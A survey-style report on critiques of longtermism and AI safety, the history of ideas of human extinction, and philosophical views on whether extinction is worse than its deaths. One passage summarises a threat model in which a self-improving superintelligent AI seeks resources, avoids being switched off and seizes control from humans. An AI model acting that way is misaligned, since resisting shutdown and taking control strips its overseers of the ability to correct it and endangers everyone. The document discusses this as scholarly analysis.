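# Critiques of Longtermism and AI Safety from Historians and Philosophers of Human Extinction

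## What longtermism and AI safety claim, and who objects

Longtermism is the view that making the long-term future go better is a key moral priority of our time. Philosophers at the University of Oxford developed it over the past two decades, alongside research into what might destroy humanity. Many people in both fields came to regard advanced artificial intelligence (AI) as the greatest danger. AI safety is research and advocacy aimed at preventing advanced AI from causing catastrophe, especially through loss of human control.

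Some of the fiercest opposition comes from scholars who study human extinction. Émile Torres, the best known of them, once defended longtermism in print but called it "quite possibly the most dangerous secular belief system in the world today" in the 2021 Aeon essay *Against longtermism*.

### The weak claim and the strong one

The definition above, from Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad (2025), is the weak form of longtermism. It appears in *Essays on Longtermism*, a volume that includes both critics and supporters. Ordinary long-term thinking covers decades, perhaps a century, whereas longtermists argue that people should weigh effects thousands or millions of years away. Because "a key priority" allows for other priorities, someone could hold the weak view and still give most of their money to malaria charities.

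Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, defend the much more demanding claim that impact on the far future is the most important feature of our actions today. According to Thornley's *Summary* of the paper, the thesis has an axiological version, about how valuable our actions are, and a deontic version, about what we should do. The axiological version concerns "the most important decision situations", by which Greaves and MacAskill mean a society or a philanthropist deciding how to spend money on any cause, and a person choosing a career. They claim that in those situations every option that is near-best overall is also near-best for the far future, and delivers much larger benefits in the far future than in the near future. The far future here starts about a century from now. The benefits are expected benefits given present information, since nobody knows the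 actual effects.

Critics and defenders often argue about different versions of longtermism. In *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, Greaves and Tarsney (2023) point out that the standard case is minimal: it covers a small set of risks and choices, at today's levels of spending. Many longtermists are attracted to a more expansive view, on which the far future determines the value of our options in nearly every choice, and this view worries many critics. Defenders can fairly complain when a critic reads the expansive view into the minimal argument, but the complaint is weaker when their own colleagues talk and spend as though the expansive view were true.

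In *The Dangerous Ideas of “Longtermism” and “Existential Risk”* (Current Affairs, 2021), Torres writes that we ought to care equally about people no matter when they exist, and offers the slogan "Care about the long term" but "don't be a longtermist". Torres rejects the further idea that we owe it to the universe to fill the future with as much value as possible.

### Existential risk, effective altruism and transhumanism

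Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who founded Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute in 2005, introduced the term "existential risk" in 2002. Torres (2015), in *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk*, quotes his main definition of it as a risk whose bad outcome "would either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Torres was then working within the field and trying to fix the definition.

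Bostrom's definition of existential risk includes disasters that everyone survives, such as a dictatorship that never ends. It also refers to threats to "Earth-originating intelligent life", which need not be *Homo sapiens*. Greaves and MacAskill likewise use "human" to include any descendants of comparable moral status, even non-biological ones. A future in which digital minds had replaced people could therefore count as a success.

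That possibility brings in transhumanism, the view that humans should use technology to radically alter their bodies and minds. Bostrom is among its leading advocates. Torres treats it as a component of longtermism and reads "our potential" as a programme to subjugate nature, replace humanity with a superior posthuman species, colonise space and run vast numbers of happy minds on computers. Bostrom's writings give that reading some support. It fits Greaves and MacAskill less well, because they also apply their argument to a future without space settlement or digital minds.

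Longtermism grew out of effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with a given amount of money or time. Effective altruism starts from Peter Singer's argument, made in the early 1970s, that if you would ruin your clothes to pull a drowning child out of a pond, you should also give up luxuries to save a child dying far away. Effective altruists ask which charities save the most lives per dollar. According to Crary (2023), the movement at first focused on poverty in the global South and animals in factory farms, and grew until its affiliated groups directed over $400 million a year.

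In *Why Effective Altruism and “Longtermism” Are Toxic Ideologies*, an interview with Nathan J. Robinson of Current Affairs, Torres says that some effective altruists turned to the far future after reading a 2003 paper by Bostrom on how many people might one day live. In Torres's account, they reasoned that if they wanted to help as many people as possible, and nearly all the people who will ever live are still to come, they should focus on the far future. Torres concedes that effective altruists need not be utilitarians, and that a number of longtermists do give to the global poor.

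### From a vast future to AI

The longtermist argument for AI safety has four steps. First, the future could contain an enormous number of worthwhile lives. Second, an existential catastrophe would mean losing them. Third, AI is the most likely cause of such a catastrophe this century; the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, for instance, puts the risk from superintelligent machines at 1 in 10 and the risk from climate change at 1 in 1,000. Fourth, work done now can lower the risk. The argument concludes that AI safety is at or near the top of the list of priorities.

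The fear concerns artificial superintelligence (ASI), a hypothetical AI far more capable than humans in nearly every domain. Greaves and MacAskill describe a takeover scenario in which an AI of roughly human ability designs better versions of itself and soon becomes superintelligent. Whatever its aims, gaining resources and avoiding being switched off would help it achieve them, so it would have reason to seize control and to eliminate or permanently suppress human beings. They also describe a scenario in which an authoritarian state builds ASI first and uses it to make its ideology permanent.

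They do not classify AI as an extinction risk. An artificial superintelligence that took over might settle the stars and create a huge workforce of artificial minds, so the future could be just as populous. But humanity would lose control over whether that future was good.

They assume at least a 0.1% chance of an AI catastrophe as bad as extinction over the coming century, far below the median estimate of 5% in a survey of 352 AI researchers. They estimate that $1 billion of carefully targeted spending would avert at least 1% of this risk, lowering it by 0.001 percentage points. Even on their smallest estimate of the number of future lives, a hundred trillion on Earth, each $100 would then do as much good as saving 100 lives. By comparison, malaria bednets save a life for about $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100.

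Assuming the same small future, further asteroid detection yields 0.00003 lives per $100 and pandemic preparedness yields 0.02, both less than bednets. Only AI safety still does better than bednets, but Greaves and MacAskill admit there is "no hard quantitative evidence" about its cost-effectiveness. For a reader who finds galactic civilisations too speculative, the case for strong longtermism therefore relies heavily on a guess about AI.

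### AI safety without longtermism

A person can care about AI safety and ignore all of this. If we use the same figures but count only the eight billion or so people now alive, each $100 saves about 0.008 lives, a third of what bednets achieve. If we also replace the deliberately cautious 0.1% with the surveyed researchers' 5%, the figure rises to 0.4 lives, sixteen times what bednets achieve. The calculation is crude because some of the catastrophes behind that 5% might leave people alive, many of today's eight billion will have died of other causes before a disaster late in the century, and the 1% is still a guess. But it shows that when the far future is left out, the dispute is about how likely the catastrophe is and whether money can prevent it.

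Much of the public argument is already made in those terms. "Doomer" is a common label, often hostile, for someone who thinks that ASI built under present conditions would probably kill everyone. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares put that claim in the title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. People can object to being killed without a theory about trillions of unborn people. The label is used loosely, though. In *Existential Risks in an Age of Science*, Schliesser (2026) applies "doomerist" to people alarmed about climate as well as those alarmed about AI, finds it peculiar that the two groups hardly interact, and notes that expectations vary widely within each.

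In this report, an accelerationist is someone who wants advanced AI developed as fast as possible. Some use the tag "e/acc", for effective accelerationism. Prakash Narayanan, who once had the tag in his online profile but later left the movement, debated the podcaster Liron Shapira in Shapira's *There’s ZERO Chance of AI Doom By 2050*. Narayanan put the probability of doom by 2050 at "literally zero", but gave a 5% chance that every human body would be discarded for a silicon substrate by then. He apparently does not count that outcome as doom, though Torres would. Most people now living can expect to be alive in 2050, so neither side needs to appeal to the far future.

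People can support slowing AI without much fear of extinction. In Shapira's *This Harvard Prof Says AI Alignment Will BACKFIRE*, Stephen Casper, a computer scientist who is joining Harvard's public policy school, supports an AI pause although he is relatively unworried about rogue superintelligence. He worries that a handful of companies will use very powerful AI to control a weakened public, so he would also halt research on aligning superintelligent systems with their creators' goals.

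### The critics

Torres has degrees in philosophy and neuroscience and a doctorate from Hannover. Routledge published their dissertation, a history of thinking about human extinction, in 2023. Torres once worked within the field, according to their curriculum vitae. In 2017 they spent four days as a visiting researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute and published *Morality, Foresight, and Human Flourishing*, an introduction to existential risks with a foreword by the astronomer Martin Rees. In a 2018 chapter they argued for prioritising the problem of controlling superintelligence. In 2019 they spent some months at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and gave a talk there on why the survival of our lineage should be a global priority. By 2021 they had turned against the field and publicly attacked it in Current Affairs and Aeon.

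That history makes Torres's account of the community's conduct more credible, but it doesn't support the philosophical arguments. Longtermists who answered the 2021 essays accused Torres of mistaking one techno-utopian strand for the whole view and of quoting selectively. They have a point about at least one quotation. Torres quotes a line in which Bostrom gives the reduction of existential risk all of the top four places on a list of priorities, but omits the start of the sentence, which limits the claim to standard utilitarians.

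Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, and Torres coined the acronym TESCREAL for seven movements, including longtermism, that they regard as one bundle with roots in eugenics. Alice Crary, a moral philosopher at the New School in New York, attacks the consequentialist core of longtermism, the idea that right action means producing the most value. In *The toxic ideology of longtermism*, she also sets out to expose its "material harms". She and Torres organised a 2024 conference against "AI apocalypticism". Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, who worked in existential-risk research themselves, object that too narrow a group is deciding for humanity.

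The philosopher David Thorstad, who edited *Essays on Longtermism* with Greaves, disputes the assumptions about risk and population that produce the enormous numbers in longtermist arguments. PhilPapers, a bibliographic index of philosophy, lists his work among the key objections to longtermism.

Not every expert on the history of extinction is a critic. Thomas Moynihan is a historian who worked at the Future of Humanity Institute. His book *X-Risk* covers much of the same history as Torres's work but draws the opposite lesson, that discovering we could go extinct gave us a reason to take responsibility for the future. Torres quotes Moynihan's phrase "secularised doctrine of salvation" as evidence that longtermism is a religion, but acknowledges that Moynihan meant it approvingly.

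### Four kinds of objection

Torres's essay in Current Affairs combines objections that need different answers. One is that longtermism's ethics is wrong. As Torres presents it, Greaves and MacAskill's argument makes no fundamental moral distinction between saving a living person and creating a new one, which Torres finds absurd. Only moral philosophy can settle this objection, so better forecasts about AI would not help.

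Critics may instead dispute the probabilities. Torres argues in the interview with Robinson that we are clueless about the world a thousand years from now, let alone a billion. Others challenge the forecast about AI. The psychologist Steven Pinker holds that doomers treat intelligence as a single quantity that can grow without limit, when any real system solves some problems and not others and must learn about the world by observation and experiment. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, the blogger Scott Alexander replies that he needs only the fact that each generation of models is more intelligent than the last, and the expectation that one of them will surpass us. *Consciousness Still Matters*, an essay in The Hinternet, contends that much of Yudkowsky and Soares's argument makes sense only if machines become conscious. None of these disputes about AI depends on the moral standing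 of future people.

Another objection is that the ideas are dangerous if people believe them. Torres cites the Swedish scholar Olle Häggström, who worried that a political leader who took Bostrom's arithmetic seriously might use it to excuse atrocities. In the interview, Torres distinguishes the danger that believers will neglect present suffering from the danger that they will think violence is justified. Neither charge requires longtermism to be false. Robinson countered that if the premises are right, the alarming conclusions are correct, and Torres had to return to the ethics and the forecasts to answer.

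Finally, critics accuse institutions of doing harm. Torres says that three colleagues withdrew from joint projects under pressure from longtermists, and also retells a story from Simon Jenkins, an early effective altruist. By Jenkins's account, he criticised one of the movement's ideas in its Facebook group, and within an hour his post was gone and an employee of the Centre for Effective Altruism had phoned to tell him not to question the movement. These accounts are personal testimony and would need to be checked as such.

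Refuting one of these objections does not refute the others. A proof that failing to create happy people is as bad as killing them would not excuse that telephone call, and a proof that the call never happened would not make superintelligence more likely. The objections also threaten different positions. If Torres is right about the ethics, strong longtermism has a serious problem, but someone who fears that AI will kill the people now alive has no reason to change their mind. If Pinker is right about intelligence, that person loses their main reason for worry, while longtermists can fund work on pandemics instead.

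## How historians explain the idea of human extinction

Two centuries ago, nearly everyone in the Western world assumed that humanity could not die out. Émile Torres and Thomas Moynihan have each written a book on how that changed. They agree about most of the events but interpret them differently. Torres's *Human Extinction* (2023) presents the history as a series of shocks to Western confidence, while Moynihan's *X-Risk* (2020) presents it as a discovery and an achievement.

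### Torres's five moods

Torres divides the history into "existential moods", each a widely shared sense of how vulnerable humanity is to annihilation. Four ruptures separate the moods, and Torres describes them in *We're all gonna die!* (Salon, 2023), a short version of the history.

During the oldest mood, which lasted from ancient Greece to the middle of the nineteenth century, people thought humanity was indestructible. Some Greeks nevertheless expected it to die out. Xenophanes, born around 570 BC, knew of fossil sea creatures on Malta and Paros, and proposed that Earth alternates between dry phases, when life flourishes, and wet phases, when floods kill every human being. After each flood, humanity returns. Torres calls this extinction in the "weak" sense because it is temporary. Extinction in the "strong" sense, the kind people fear now, is permanent, and Torres dates that idea to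 the nineteenth century.

Christianity then made even temporary extinction unthinkable. Torres says that asking a medieval Christian whether humanity could go extinct would have been like asking whether circles can have corners. Christians believed that every human being is immortal, so humanity, as the sum of human beings, must be immortal too. They also believed that God's plan for the cosmos required people, since otherwise nobody would be left to receive justice. They expected humanity to survive the apocalypse, which would transform the world.

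Before the second mood could emerge, people had to find permanent extinction conceivable and believe that something could actually cause it. Torres illustrates the difference with unicorns, which people can conceive of but don't expect to encounter. Extinction became conceivable in the nineteenth century as religion's hold on the educated classes weakened. Physicists identified a cause in the 1850s, when they formulated the second law of thermodynamics and concluded from it that the Sun would burn out, Earth would freeze and the whole universe would run down into a lifeless equilibrium. They expected this to take tens of millions of years, so in the second mood extinction seemed certain but remote.

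Human extinction became a near-term danger in the mid-1950s. Torres stresses that the bombing of Hiroshima had not made it one, since for about a decade most people thought atomic bombs could ruin civilisation but not end the species. The hydrogen bomb was far more powerful. If the yield of the largest one ever exploded were represented by the height of Mount Everest, the Hiroshima bomb's would be just under nine feet. In 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, code-named Castle Bravo, in the Marshall Islands. Its yield was two and a half times what its designers expected, and scientists detected the fallout in North America, India, Europe and Australia. On 23 December that year, Bertrand Russell warned a radio audience of about eight million of "universal death".

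For most of the Cold War, scientists still believed, as they had since about the 1850s, that earthquakes, eruptions and floods only ever do local damage. In 1980 Luis and Walter Alvarez and their colleagues argued that an asteroid had killed the dinosaurs, citing a thin layer of the rare element iridium at sites around the world. Sceptics asked where the crater was. Its identification at Chicxulub in Mexico in 1990 persuaded nearly all of them and began a fourth mood, in which nature too seemed able to kill everyone without much warning.

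Torres names no comparable discovery for the current mood, which is the belief that the twenty-first century will be more dangerous than the twentieth. Much of the dread concerns climate change and artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people across most kinds of task.

Secularisation is the weakest part of this account. Torres says the loss of faith spread from the educated classes to the general public during the 1960s, but also that concern about annihilation took hold "almost overnight" after the Castle Bravo test in 1954. If Christian belief made extinction unthinkable, much of Russell's audience should have found him unintelligible. Perhaps many believers had already stopped inferring the species' immortality from their own, but Torres would need evidence about ordinary believers to show that.

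### Moynihan's discovery

Moynihan (2020), in *How Humanity Came to Contemplate Its Possible Extinction*, a timeline adapted from his book, denies that the ancients had the idea of human extinction. He cites evidence similar to Torres's. Plato wrote of cataclysms that wipe out whole humanities, and Lucretius of humankind perishing, but both expected humanity to return in time. Torres counts this as a weak form of extinction and Moynihan doesn't, so they disagree mostly about how to define the word.

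Moynihan's history differs in that it is about value. Before 1600, he argues, people drew no clear line between how the universe works and how it ought to work, so they assumed that nothing valuable could disappear forever. From 1600 to 1800 they knew that planets and suns could perish, but they imagined a universe full of humanoids in which another populated world would replace each one lost, an attitude he calls "cosmic nonchalance". After 1800 the universe began to look empty, and "cosmic loneliness" set in. Since about 1950, in the phase he calls "astronomical value", people have seen both that they might destroy themselves and how much might be lost with them.

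Moynihan also thinks medieval philosophy helped people conceive of extinction, whereas Torres's essay treats the Middle Ages mainly as an obstacle. Nobody can reason about an unprecedented disaster while assuming that only what has happened before is possible. Around 1100 the Persian theologian Al-Ghazâlî developed a way to discuss what is logically coherent, whether or not it has ever happened. Christian philosophers such as William of Ockham later imagined a world with no human minds, though they were sure God would never make one. Probability theory followed, and in 1773 Joseph Lalande calculated the chance of a comet hitting Earth. Moynihan credits Kant with the crucial philosophical step of recognizing that valuable things may be destroyed irreversibly, even if we prefer to think they can't be.

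Moynihan draws the moral conclusion that people can take full responsibility for themselves only when they realise what they stand to lose. Moynihan (2019) therefore presents existential-risk research as a continuation of the Enlightenment project.

Tyler Harper, who teaches environmental studies at Bates College, thinks Moynihan's account is far too cheerful. In *Elites Against Extinction*, a review of *X-Risk*, Harper (2021) calls the book "wildly Panglossian" and suggests that Moynihan's closeness to the Future of Humanity Institute is no accident. He also objects that Moynihan never uses the word "eugenics", although several of the thinkers Moynihan admires were eugenicists. The closeness to the institute proves little, since a historian can work alongside people and still describe them accurately. The omission matters more, because readers would see Moynihan's story of growing responsibility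 differently if they knew that some of its heroes thought responsibility required eugenics.

### Fossils, a novel and a bomb

From the 1740s, naturalists puzzled over enormous bones from Siberia and America. Georges Cuvier showed that they belonged to mammoths and mastodons, and by 1800 he had identified 23 extinct species. Moynihan sees this as part of the collapse of the old belief that nature never permanently loses anything. Torres's Salon essay goes from Christianity to thermodynamics without mentioning Cuvier. But in *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, Beard and Torres (2024) give four reasons why the idea of human extinction came so late, and refer readers to Moynihan for all four. They put first scientists' rejection of the idea that species could go extinct.

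Another of their reasons is that most people believed humans were fundamentally separate from the rest of nature, so the extinction of mammoths seemed to have no bearing on them. Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* (1859) removed that separation, but Harper and Moynihan disagree about how evolutionary theory affected ideas of human extinction. Harper thinks no text did more to change nineteenth-century English-speaking readers' ideas on the subject, because Darwin presented extinction as ordinary and gradual, and therefore something people might foresee and plan against. Moynihan thinks early evolutionary theory reassured readers, who trusted in progress and worried about degeneration instead of extinction.

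In Mary Shelley's 1826 novel *The Last Man*, the hero, Lionel, watches everyone else die in the late twenty-first century, most of them from a plague. Moynihan calls it the first proper depiction of an existential catastrophe in which humanity dies out but other living things carry on. Beard and Torres place it in a genre that began with Jean-Baptiste Cousin de Grainville's 1805 French novel of the same title, and they partly attribute it to the recent deaths of Shelley's husband and her friend Byron.

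By Torres's chronology, Shelley was a generation early. In Salon, Torres mentions similar scenarios, including Edgar Allan Poe's story of a comet that strips the nitrogen from the air and leaves the planet to burn in oxygen, but says few people took them seriously. Moynihan cites still earlier cases, such as Baron d'Holbach, who wrote in the 1770s that if Earth were destroyed our species would irreversibly disappear with it. That is extinction in Torres's strong sense, decades before Torres says the idea first appeared. The example counts strongly against Torres's chronology if Torres means that nobody had the idea earlier, but hardly at all if Torres means that few educated people believed it. Shelley's novel can be a milestone for Moynihan, who looks for first statements of the idea, and still be an exception for Torres, who looks for general opinion.

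The two agree most closely on nuclear weapons, which both say turned extinction from a speculation into a pressing danger. Moynihan gives more weight to Hiroshima. He thinks it shook people's faith in progress and led them to suspect that technological intelligence might be rare and even self-defeating. That suspicion grew in the 1960s, when astronomers listened for signals from other civilisations and heard nothing. If there are no other civilisations, a war that kills everyone also removes the only minds that could care about anything.

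The people Torres cites from the 1950s had a more immediate fear of how people would die. Russell described most of humanity dying by "a slow torture of disease and disintegration", and he and Albert Einstein used nearly the same words in their 1955 manifesto. But concern about the loss of future generations also predates longtermism. In *The Fate of the Earth* (1982), the journalist Jonathan Schell stressed the moral significance of cutting off humanity's entire future. About the same time, the astronomer Carl Sagan calculated that 500 trillion people might yet live if humanity lasted another ten million years on Earth.

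### From scattered warnings to a discipline

Beard and Torres date existential-risk studies as a unified field to Bostrom's 2002 paper, which introduced the term "existential risk". Scientists before him had mostly warned about one danger at a time, explaining, for example, how nuclear war could start firestorms whose soot would block sunlight, making crops fail and people starve. Bostrom treated all such dangers as one class. Beard and Torres describe three "waves" of research, which differ in their definitions, values, classifications and methods.

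In the transhumanist wave, people worried about extinction because it would prevent a vast and splendid future. Bostrom combined transhumanism with the total view, on which one outcome is better than another if and only if it contains more total wellbeing. He sorted catastrophes by what happens to humanity's potential. In a "bang" intelligent life dies out suddenly, while in a "crunch" people survive but never become posthuman. The other two categories presuppose that posthumans have arrived. In a "shriek" some narrow and undesirable form of posthumanity takes over, and in a "whimper" a posthuman civilisation slowly loses everything worth valuing.

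Researchers in this wave kept the older method of tracing causes and added arguments from our own place in history. In the philosopher John Leslie's version of the "doomsday argument", you treat yourself as a random draw from all the humans who will ever live. Up to about 100 billion have lived so far. If the final total is 200 billion, you had an even chance of being among the first 100 billion, but if it is 100 trillion, the chance was one in a thousand. Your early position therefore multiplies the odds of the short future over the long one by 500, whatever odds you started from. Beard and Torres note that outsiders tend to be sceptical of such reasoning.

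The next wave came after 2009 from effective altruists, who had no prior commitment to transhumanism but still wanted to produce as much value as possible. In 2015 Owen Cotton-Barratt and Toby Ord redefined an existential catastrophe as an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Their example was a global totalitarian state that oppresses everyone for a time and then collapses. Bostrom's definition excludes this case because humanity's potential survives. Theirs can include it because, when the regime takes power, it may well last forever, which would greatly reduce expected value.

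Effective altruists also chose problems differently, by asking how important, neglected and tractable each one was. According to Beard and Torres, many longtermists came to favour work on controlling AI because they thought extra effort would achieve more there than in crowded areas such as nuclear security and climate change. They did not necessarily think AI was the most likely cause of catastrophe. Surveys of experts and explicit numerical guesses became common, and new money paid for new research centres.

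The systems wave developed as people from disaster studies, earth science and public policy joined the field. They asked why a shock would be fatal as well as what the shock might be. Hin-Yan Liu, Kristian Cedervall Lauta and Matthijs Maas, for example, distinguish hazards, vulnerabilities and exposures. A supervolcano is a hazard, a farming system that can fail worldwide is a vulnerability, and the dimming of sunlight that connects the two is an exposure. A fragile enough society might succumb to a modest shock, a danger that a list of spectacular hazards would miss.

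Values changed as well. Karin Kuhlemann, a lawyer and public policy researcher, complains that researchers in the field prefer "sexy" risks, which are sudden, technological and easy to assign to a discipline, and neglect "unsexy" ones such as soil erosion and freshwater shortage. She thinks an existential catastrophe would be bad because of the harm to living people, and on that view a disaster that kills nearly everyone is almost as bad as one that kills everyone.

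Beard and Torres took part in the history they describe. They place themselves in the systems wave and count Torres's work on people who might destroy the world, by malice or by mistake, among its advances. They acknowledge that the waves did not follow one another neatly and that many researchers moved between them. Their tone is far milder than that of Torres's attacks on longtermism. An earlier version (Beard and Torres 2020) came out before those attacks, and in the 2024 text they still conclude that longtermism and the systems approach both offer valuable insights.

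### What an idea's origins can prove

Inferring that a belief is false from its origin commits the genetic fallacy. Inferring that it is true from its origin is no better, so having Kant as an intellectual predecessor doesn't support the claims of existential-risk research. History can still be useful in an argument.

A historian can show that an assumption is optional by finding serious people who managed without it, and Beard and Torres give many examples. Russell and Einstein campaigned against nuclear annihilation without looking forward to a posthuman civilisation, and Kuhlemann studies global catastrophe while rejecting the total view. Someone who dislikes both doctrines can therefore work on preventing extinction without accepting either. The doctrines might still be true, as Beard and Torres concede when they say that the doctrines' unpopularity limits the field's research and alliances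 while "not necessarily undermining the truth of its claims".

Against longtermism, Torres needs the stronger claim that its framing of extinction was a choice. Interviewed by R.U. Sirius (2023) in *TESCREALism. Has The Silicon Valley Ruling Class Gone To Crazy Town?*, Torres says that earlier writers emphasised the deaths more than the lost potential, and that the concept of existential risk reversed this. Bostrom's definition supports Torres's account, because it groups extinction with a permanently stunted civilisation on the grounds that both involve lost potential. Torres acknowledges that others had made the argument before, and the examples of Schell and Sagan suggest it was better known than Torres implies, but nobody had built a discipline on it. However, a framing can be chosen because it is right. A longtermist can say that Bostrom saw what Russell had missed, and Torres then needs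 an ethical argument against the framing.

The chapter *Endgame Philosophy* in *Calamity Theory* makes a similar complaint about dates. Bostrom holds that human-made existential risk began in 1945, and the chapter connects this view with the field's neglect of genocide and of Indigenous responses to it. Bostrom's general point is hard to dispute if "existential" refers to the whole species, since earlier weapons could not have killed everyone. But using the species as the unit is a choice, and whole peoples have already faced the end of their existence.

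History does most to discredit a belief when it shows that people would have held it whatever the evidence. In both books, the best examples are beliefs that humanity was safe. Christians ruled out extinction without considering fossils, and the philosophers Kant criticised believed that value was permanent because they found the idea agreeable. Fears of extinction, by contrast, followed the evidence, if Torres has the history right. Few people worried about extinction after Hiroshima, but many did after fallout from Castle Bravo was found on several continents. Palaeontologists resisted the theory that an asteroid killed the dinosaurs until somebody found the crater. Calling these fears moods or traumas therefore does not discredit them.

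Fear of AI might be different, since no single discovery caused it. Beard and Torres report that Eliezer Yudkowsky began as a singularitarian, someone who thinks that runaway machine intelligence would be good and wants to help bring it about, and that he has since disavowed everything he wrote in 2002 or earlier. His change of mind counts against a critic's possible suspicion that people who spent the 1990s expecting godlike machines were bound to end up fearing them, because someone who longs for a technology has a strong motive to think it safe. Kuhlemann suggests a motive for believing in the danger, which is that technological risks flatter human ingenuity. Neither motive comes close to showing what these people would have believed if the arguments about AI had been worse, and Torres can attack longtermist ethics without showing it.

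Harper draws much more modest conclusions from history. He says he does not want to portray today's researchers as villains, and calls Torres's claim that Bostrom's philosophy has the ingredients of genocide "rather hyperbolic". He wants people who invoke the past to face all of it. Beard and Bronson (2023) review changes to the Doomsday Clock, which the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* has used since 1947 to signal the danger of global destruction, to find practical lessons, such as the value of modelling extreme scenarios. Those lessons would hold even if longtermism were false.

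Moynihan has to support the belief that humanity could go extinct rather than debunk it, so he must show that people came to it by discovering facts. He can show this for fossils, thermodynamics and asteroids. His moral conclusion is harder to support. Humanity could vanish for good, and if we are able to kill everyone, we plainly ought to take care not to, as Torres would agree. But on Harper's reading, *X-Risk* ends with a duty to realise our full potential by enhancing our bodies and leaving Earth, and we could not have learned from fossils or telescopes that we have such a duty.

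## Whether extinction is worse than the deaths it involves

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the Oxford philosopher Derek Parfit compared three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of humanity, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Nearly anyone would rank them in that order, from best to worst. Parfit expected most people to say the bigger difference is between peace and the 99% war, because that is where nearly all the deaths are. He thought the difference between the two wars was far greater, because only the 99% war would leave survivors (about eighty million today), whose descendants might rebuild civilisation and carry on for a very long time.

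Longtermists need Parfit to be at least roughly right, since their case for AI safety depends on counting lost future lives.

Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, distinguishes Going Extinct, the process of dying out, from Being Extinct, the state of no longer existing, much as we distinguish dying from being dead. You might fear a painful death but feel nothing about no longer existing, or you might dread both. Torres thinks nearly everyone agrees that Going Extinct would be bad at least insofar as it made people suffer or killed them early, and calls this the "consensus view". In Torres's view, people disagree about what Being Extinct adds.

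According to equivalence views, extinction is bad only insofar as the process of dying out is bad. According to further-loss views, extinction is also bad because of what is lost once humanity no longer exists. Pro-extinctionists hold that it would be better if humanity no longer existed.

Torres illustrates the three positions with a graph that plots how bad things are against how many people have died in a catastrophe lasting a week. The line climbs steadily with the deaths. Once everyone has died, an equivalence theorist draws the line level, because the worst has already happened. A further-loss theorist draws it rising straight up, by a few inches if the loss is moderate and by thousands of feet or even miles if Parfit is right. A pro-extinctionist draws it falling, though pro-extinctionists disagree about how far. Simon Knutsson calls an empty world the best possible one but would not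 call it good, whereas David Benatar apparently would.

Extinction becomes inevitable slightly before the last person dies, because a population that is too small lacks the genetic diversity to recover. Estimates of the minimum viable population range from 150 to 40,000 people. Parfit's hypothetical war, which kills 99% of people, would leave about 80 million of eight billion alive, far more than the highest estimate.

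### The case for equivalence

The main argument for an equivalence view is that Being Extinct has no victims. Once everyone is gone, nobody is left to miss humanity, and people who never exist can't suffer from not existing.

In 1967, the philosopher Jan Narveson incorporated this thought into a version of utilitarianism. On his version, we should increase the happiness of people who exist or will exist, but we have no duty to create extra people to increase total happiness. If a couple decides not to have children, there is no child whose happiness they have failed to promote. The same is true if every couple does this, so Narveson concluded that we have no obligation to keep the species going.

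Elizabeth Finneron-Burns reaches a similar conclusion from contractualism, T. M. Scanlon's theory that an act is wrong if it violates a principle nobody could reasonably reject. She considers four reasons why extinction might be wrong: it would stop millions of people from being born, end rational life and civilisation, cause existing people pain or death, and traumatise them. She argues that only the pain, the deaths and the trauma give anyone reasonable grounds to reject a principle that permits extinction. Causing extinction would therefore not be wrong if it did no involuntary harm to the interests of living people.

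Narveson's argument covers both what is bad and what we ought to do, while Finneron-Burns's is only about what is wrong. A contractualist could accept her argument and still think it a great pity if civilisation ended, just as someone can regret the disappearance of a language without accusing its last speakers of wronging anyone. Her argument therefore supports equivalence as a view about our duties, but leaves open whether an empty world would be worse.

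Equivalence theorists can still regard extinction as the worst possible catastrophe, simply because it would kill the most people. Dying out might also involve suffering that other disasters do not, since people could no longer console one another by saying that it isn't the end of the world. Torres calls this idea the "no-ordinary-catastrophe thesis" and traces it to Mary Shelley's *The Last Man*, whose hero suffers from loneliness as well as grief. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler argues that if people knew extinction was imminent, many would lose interest in much of what gives their lives value. Equivalence theorists can count all of this misery, since living people would feel it.

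### What might be lost

Henry Sidgwick, the Victorian utilitarian, was probably the first to spell out the opposite view. He saw nothing wrong with celibacy in itself, but in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874) he called a universal refusal to have children "the greatest of conceivable crimes". He reasoned from the total view, on which more total wellbeing is always better. If future lives would be good on the whole, ending humanity removes all the wellbeing they would have contained, and this loss matters even though nobody would miss it.

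On the total view, extinction is better if future lives would be bad on the whole. A total utilitarian therefore has to forecast the quality of the future before agreeing with Sidgwick or Parfit.

Other further-loss theorists don't count happiness at all. Hans Jonas, a German-born philosopher, argued that humans are the only creatures we know of that can take moral responsibility for what they do, and that morality would vanish with them. He derived a duty not to act in ways that would destroy the future possibility of life capable of such responsibility. Toby Ord similarly says that if we are alone in the universe, nothing else in it will ever choose something because it is right.

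Scheffler argues that people who value something, such as music or friendship, want it to last, and not merely for their own future enjoyment. If humanity disappears, there will be no more singing, jokes or acts of kindness. Others mention projects that extinction would leave unfinished, such as a complete scientific theory of the universe. The philosopher Günther Anders thought extinction would inflict a "second death" on everyone who had already died, because nobody would be left to remember them.

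Estimates of the loss vary enormously between these arguments. On the total view, the loss grows with the number of people who might have lived, and it can be far greater than the loss from the deaths of everyone now alive. Scheffler's argument doesn't require it to grow that way. Someone could agree with him that the end of music would be a real loss and still think that the deaths of eight billion people would be much worse. Such a person rejects the equivalence view but has no reason to accept strong longtermism. Critics of longtermism therefore only have to show that the loss from Being Extinct is limited, not that Being Extinct is harmless.

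### Benatar's asymmetry

Benatar, a South African philosopher, argues in *Better Never to Have Been* (2006) that coming into existence is always a harm. He compares a person's existing with the same person's never existing. If the person exists, there is pain, which is bad, and pleasure, which is good. If the person never exists, the absence of pain is good, even though nobody enjoys it, while the absence of pleasure is not bad, because nobody is deprived of it. He concludes that never existing is better, since it involves something good and nothing bad, while existence involves both. Applied to the whole species, the argument implies that Being Extinct is better than continuing to exist.

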